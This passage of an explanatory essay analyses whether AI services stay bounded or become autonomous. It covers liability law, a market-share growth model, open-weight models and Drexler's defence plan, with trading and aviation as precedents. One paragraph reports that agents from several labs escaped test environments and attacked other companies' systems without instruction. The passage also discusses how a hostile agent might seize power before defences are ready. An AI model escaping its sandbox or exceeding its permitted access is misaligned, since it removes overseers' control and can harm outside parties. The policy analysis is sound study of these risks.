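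Even once in force, these duties would do little to keep services bounded. They require that a person be able to intervene but don't require anyone to order each task, so a business running on a standing instruction could comply by having a trained supervisor and a stop button. Most shops and bookkeeping firms would not count as high-risk.

Liability law is changing sooner. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so makers can owe compensation for injuries caused by defective AI even if they were not careless. It is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of data but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a client whose AI bookkeeper chose a bad investment. It also exempts free, open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. In California, since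 January 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI can no longer defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

That rule removes one obvious way to avoid responsibility, but it doesn't resolve the harder questions that Hadfield and Koh raise. Courts rarely hold people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee very little of what it will do. One proposal is to require a registered person or company to take responsibility for everything an agent does in a transaction. Another is to let agents become legal persons, as companies are, with property that courts can seize.

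Legal personhood for AI agents would give victims someone to sue, but it would also let agents with no human wants own money and keep ordering machines indefinitely. Making a person liable for each agent avoids this danger, although that person would need enough money or insurance to pay damages.

Hadfield and Koh also suggest licensing agents for particular work, such as law or finance, the way governments license human professionals. A licence could require a fixed budget and an expiry date, neither of which liability law requires.

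### How fast the winners grow

The market model assumes that suppliers turn each percentage point of advantage into a percentage point of faster growth. If a supplier instead pays half its advantage to its owners, it takes about 118 years rather than 59 to reach half the market in the first example.

Reinvestment can also give autonomous suppliers an advantage when they are no cheaper or better than bounded ones. Suppose both kinds of supplier earn 10 percent a year on their capital. The bounded suppliers pay out half and grow by 5 percent, while the autonomous ones reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent. D is 0.05, as in the first example. This advantage lasts only while customers want the extra output, so it matters most where firms can sell to each other.

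Investors can also subsidise autonomous suppliers until they pass the threshold. In the example where autonomy loses below a 40 percent share, a subsidy worth 20 percent of sales would raise the share from 5 to 40 percent in about 18 years. Once past 40 percent, the share would keep rising without the subsidy. Backers already cover the losses of shops run by AI models, but only in tiny experiments.

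Hadfield and Koh expect AI to favour large firms. As a firm's agents work, they produce data that can improve every agent the firm owns. AI could also lower the cost of managing unrelated businesses, and in one model they cite, a few large firms suddenly replace many specialised ones. Neither effect requires autonomy, since bounded services such as self-driving cars can also pool their data.

Concentration weakens selection because there are fewer suppliers to choose between. Hendrycks imagines an optimistic future in which one well-meaning laboratory dominates the market and designs nearly all advanced AI to benefit people, but considers it highly improbable. Drexler thinks that rapid progress could concentrate AI development in one leading group, though he expects research to consist of the same kinds of tasks either way. A regulator can watch three suppliers more easily than three thousand,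 but if one of the three gives its systems an open-ended goal, a third of the economy may change at once. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer decentralisation for a similar reason, since the failure of a very large company could do enormous harm before it went out of business.

### Open weights and a single defector

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and modify the learned parameters. Even if every large company refused to sell autonomous agents, one developer could still publish a model that other firms could adapt to run autonomously. Those firms could then become autonomous themselves without waiting for an autonomous supplier to grow.

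Conversion can be added to the market model as a fraction, m, of bounded suppliers that switch each year:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)D + m(1 − s)

In the example with a threshold, the threshold disappears if m is above 0.01. Conversions then exceed the autonomous suppliers' losses whatever their share, so their share keeps rising. If 2 percent of bounded suppliers switched each year, the autonomous share would rise from 5 to 50 percent in about 44 years, although autonomous suppliers would be losing customers for most of that time.

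This makes open weights a more serious problem for bounded services than market competition alone would suggest. But publishing a model only makes conversion possible. Firms still need a reason to switch to something that loses customers, such as a belief that their rivals are about to switch. Rules can also apply to the firm that runs the agent, whoever made the model, as California's rule does.

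Drexler expects highly capable services to come before superintelligent agents, and he wants governments and others to use the interval for "unopposed preparation" against defectors. AI teams would invent attacks and design defences against them, in simulations that favoured the attacker. Security services with far more resources than any likely attacker would then watch for dangerous physical capabilities and block them, so a hostile agent built later would be outmatched despite its intelligence.

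Wei Dai asked why this interval would exist, since someone could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they were available, or use them to design one. Rohin Shah answered that Drexler would probably see little reason to do so, because an agent would not be much more capable than the services. Dai replied that Drexler would then not need to explain how to defend the world against such agents in particular. If an agent could seize power before the defences were ready, that would be a reason to build one quickly.

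Dai's objection about timing looks strong in 2026, when companies are selling always-on agents and many services are still unreliable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction, though no damage was reported, according to Claims Journal. These incidents happened before anyone had built defences on the scale Drexler has in mind, although they were not attempts to take over the world.

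Drexler's plan could still work without a long head start if defenders kept a large lead in resources. Powerful countries and companies would have to use that lead for defence rather than to gain an advantage over each other, and to accept close surveillance. The dispute also shows a limit of the market model, which measures danger by market share. An agent that loses customers every year could still do great harm before it went out of business.

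### Trading and aviation

Trading firms handed decisions to software quickly. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, handled about a fifth of US share trading in 2005 and about three fifths in 2009, according to estimates by the research firm TABB Group. In the market model, growth that fast requires a D of about 0.45, which would take a share from 5 to 50 percent in under seven years. The traders' share later fell back to around half, so the complete takeover the model predicts did not happen. These programs also had narrower goals than an autonomous business, since they chose their own trades but did not look for new lines of work.

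Nearly every condition favoured trading software. Waiting for a person was expensive, and buyers could not demand a discount from machines because exchanges match most orders without showing who placed them. Firms could also check their profits within seconds.

Other people bore some of the risk of automated trading. Hadfield and Koh report that it probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders could take on less risk than the traditional traders they had replaced, so they could not absorb the sudden selling. US regulators responded by requiring brokers to run automatic checks on the size of orders, and exchanges began to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast. Knight Capital still lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and regulators fined the firm for inadequate checks. The rules limited what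 the programs could spend but did not bring back human approval of each trade.

Autopilots also fly most of a typical airline journey. But US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner and give the captain final authority. A 2025 study for the European aviation regulator could not yet show that having one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two. In the market model, a rule requiring pilots reduces the savings from removing them to zero, because no airline may do so. An airline that keeps its pilots therefore can't lose passengers to a cheaper rival that flies without them.

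Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators have held AI in aviation to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. Gwern doubts that pilots still make flights safer, since human error causes most airline accidents. That statistic omits the accidents pilots prevent, so it cannot show whether they make flights safer overall.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model that offers a better test. Each decision-maker in a chain may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones, and the last decision should go to whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors. Suppose a pilot corrects 80 percent of the software's errors and introduces a new one 2 percent of the time, for a ratio of 40. If the software corrects 60 percent of the pilot's errors but introduces new ones only 1 percent of the time, its ratio is 60 and it should decide last. Better software could therefore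 weaken the safety case for human authority even if pilots remained good at catching mistakes.

Aviation rules are also unusually easy to enforce. Airliners are large, expensive and registered, and they land at airports where inspectors can board them. AI agents have no comparable register, and a firm can copy one without telling anybody.
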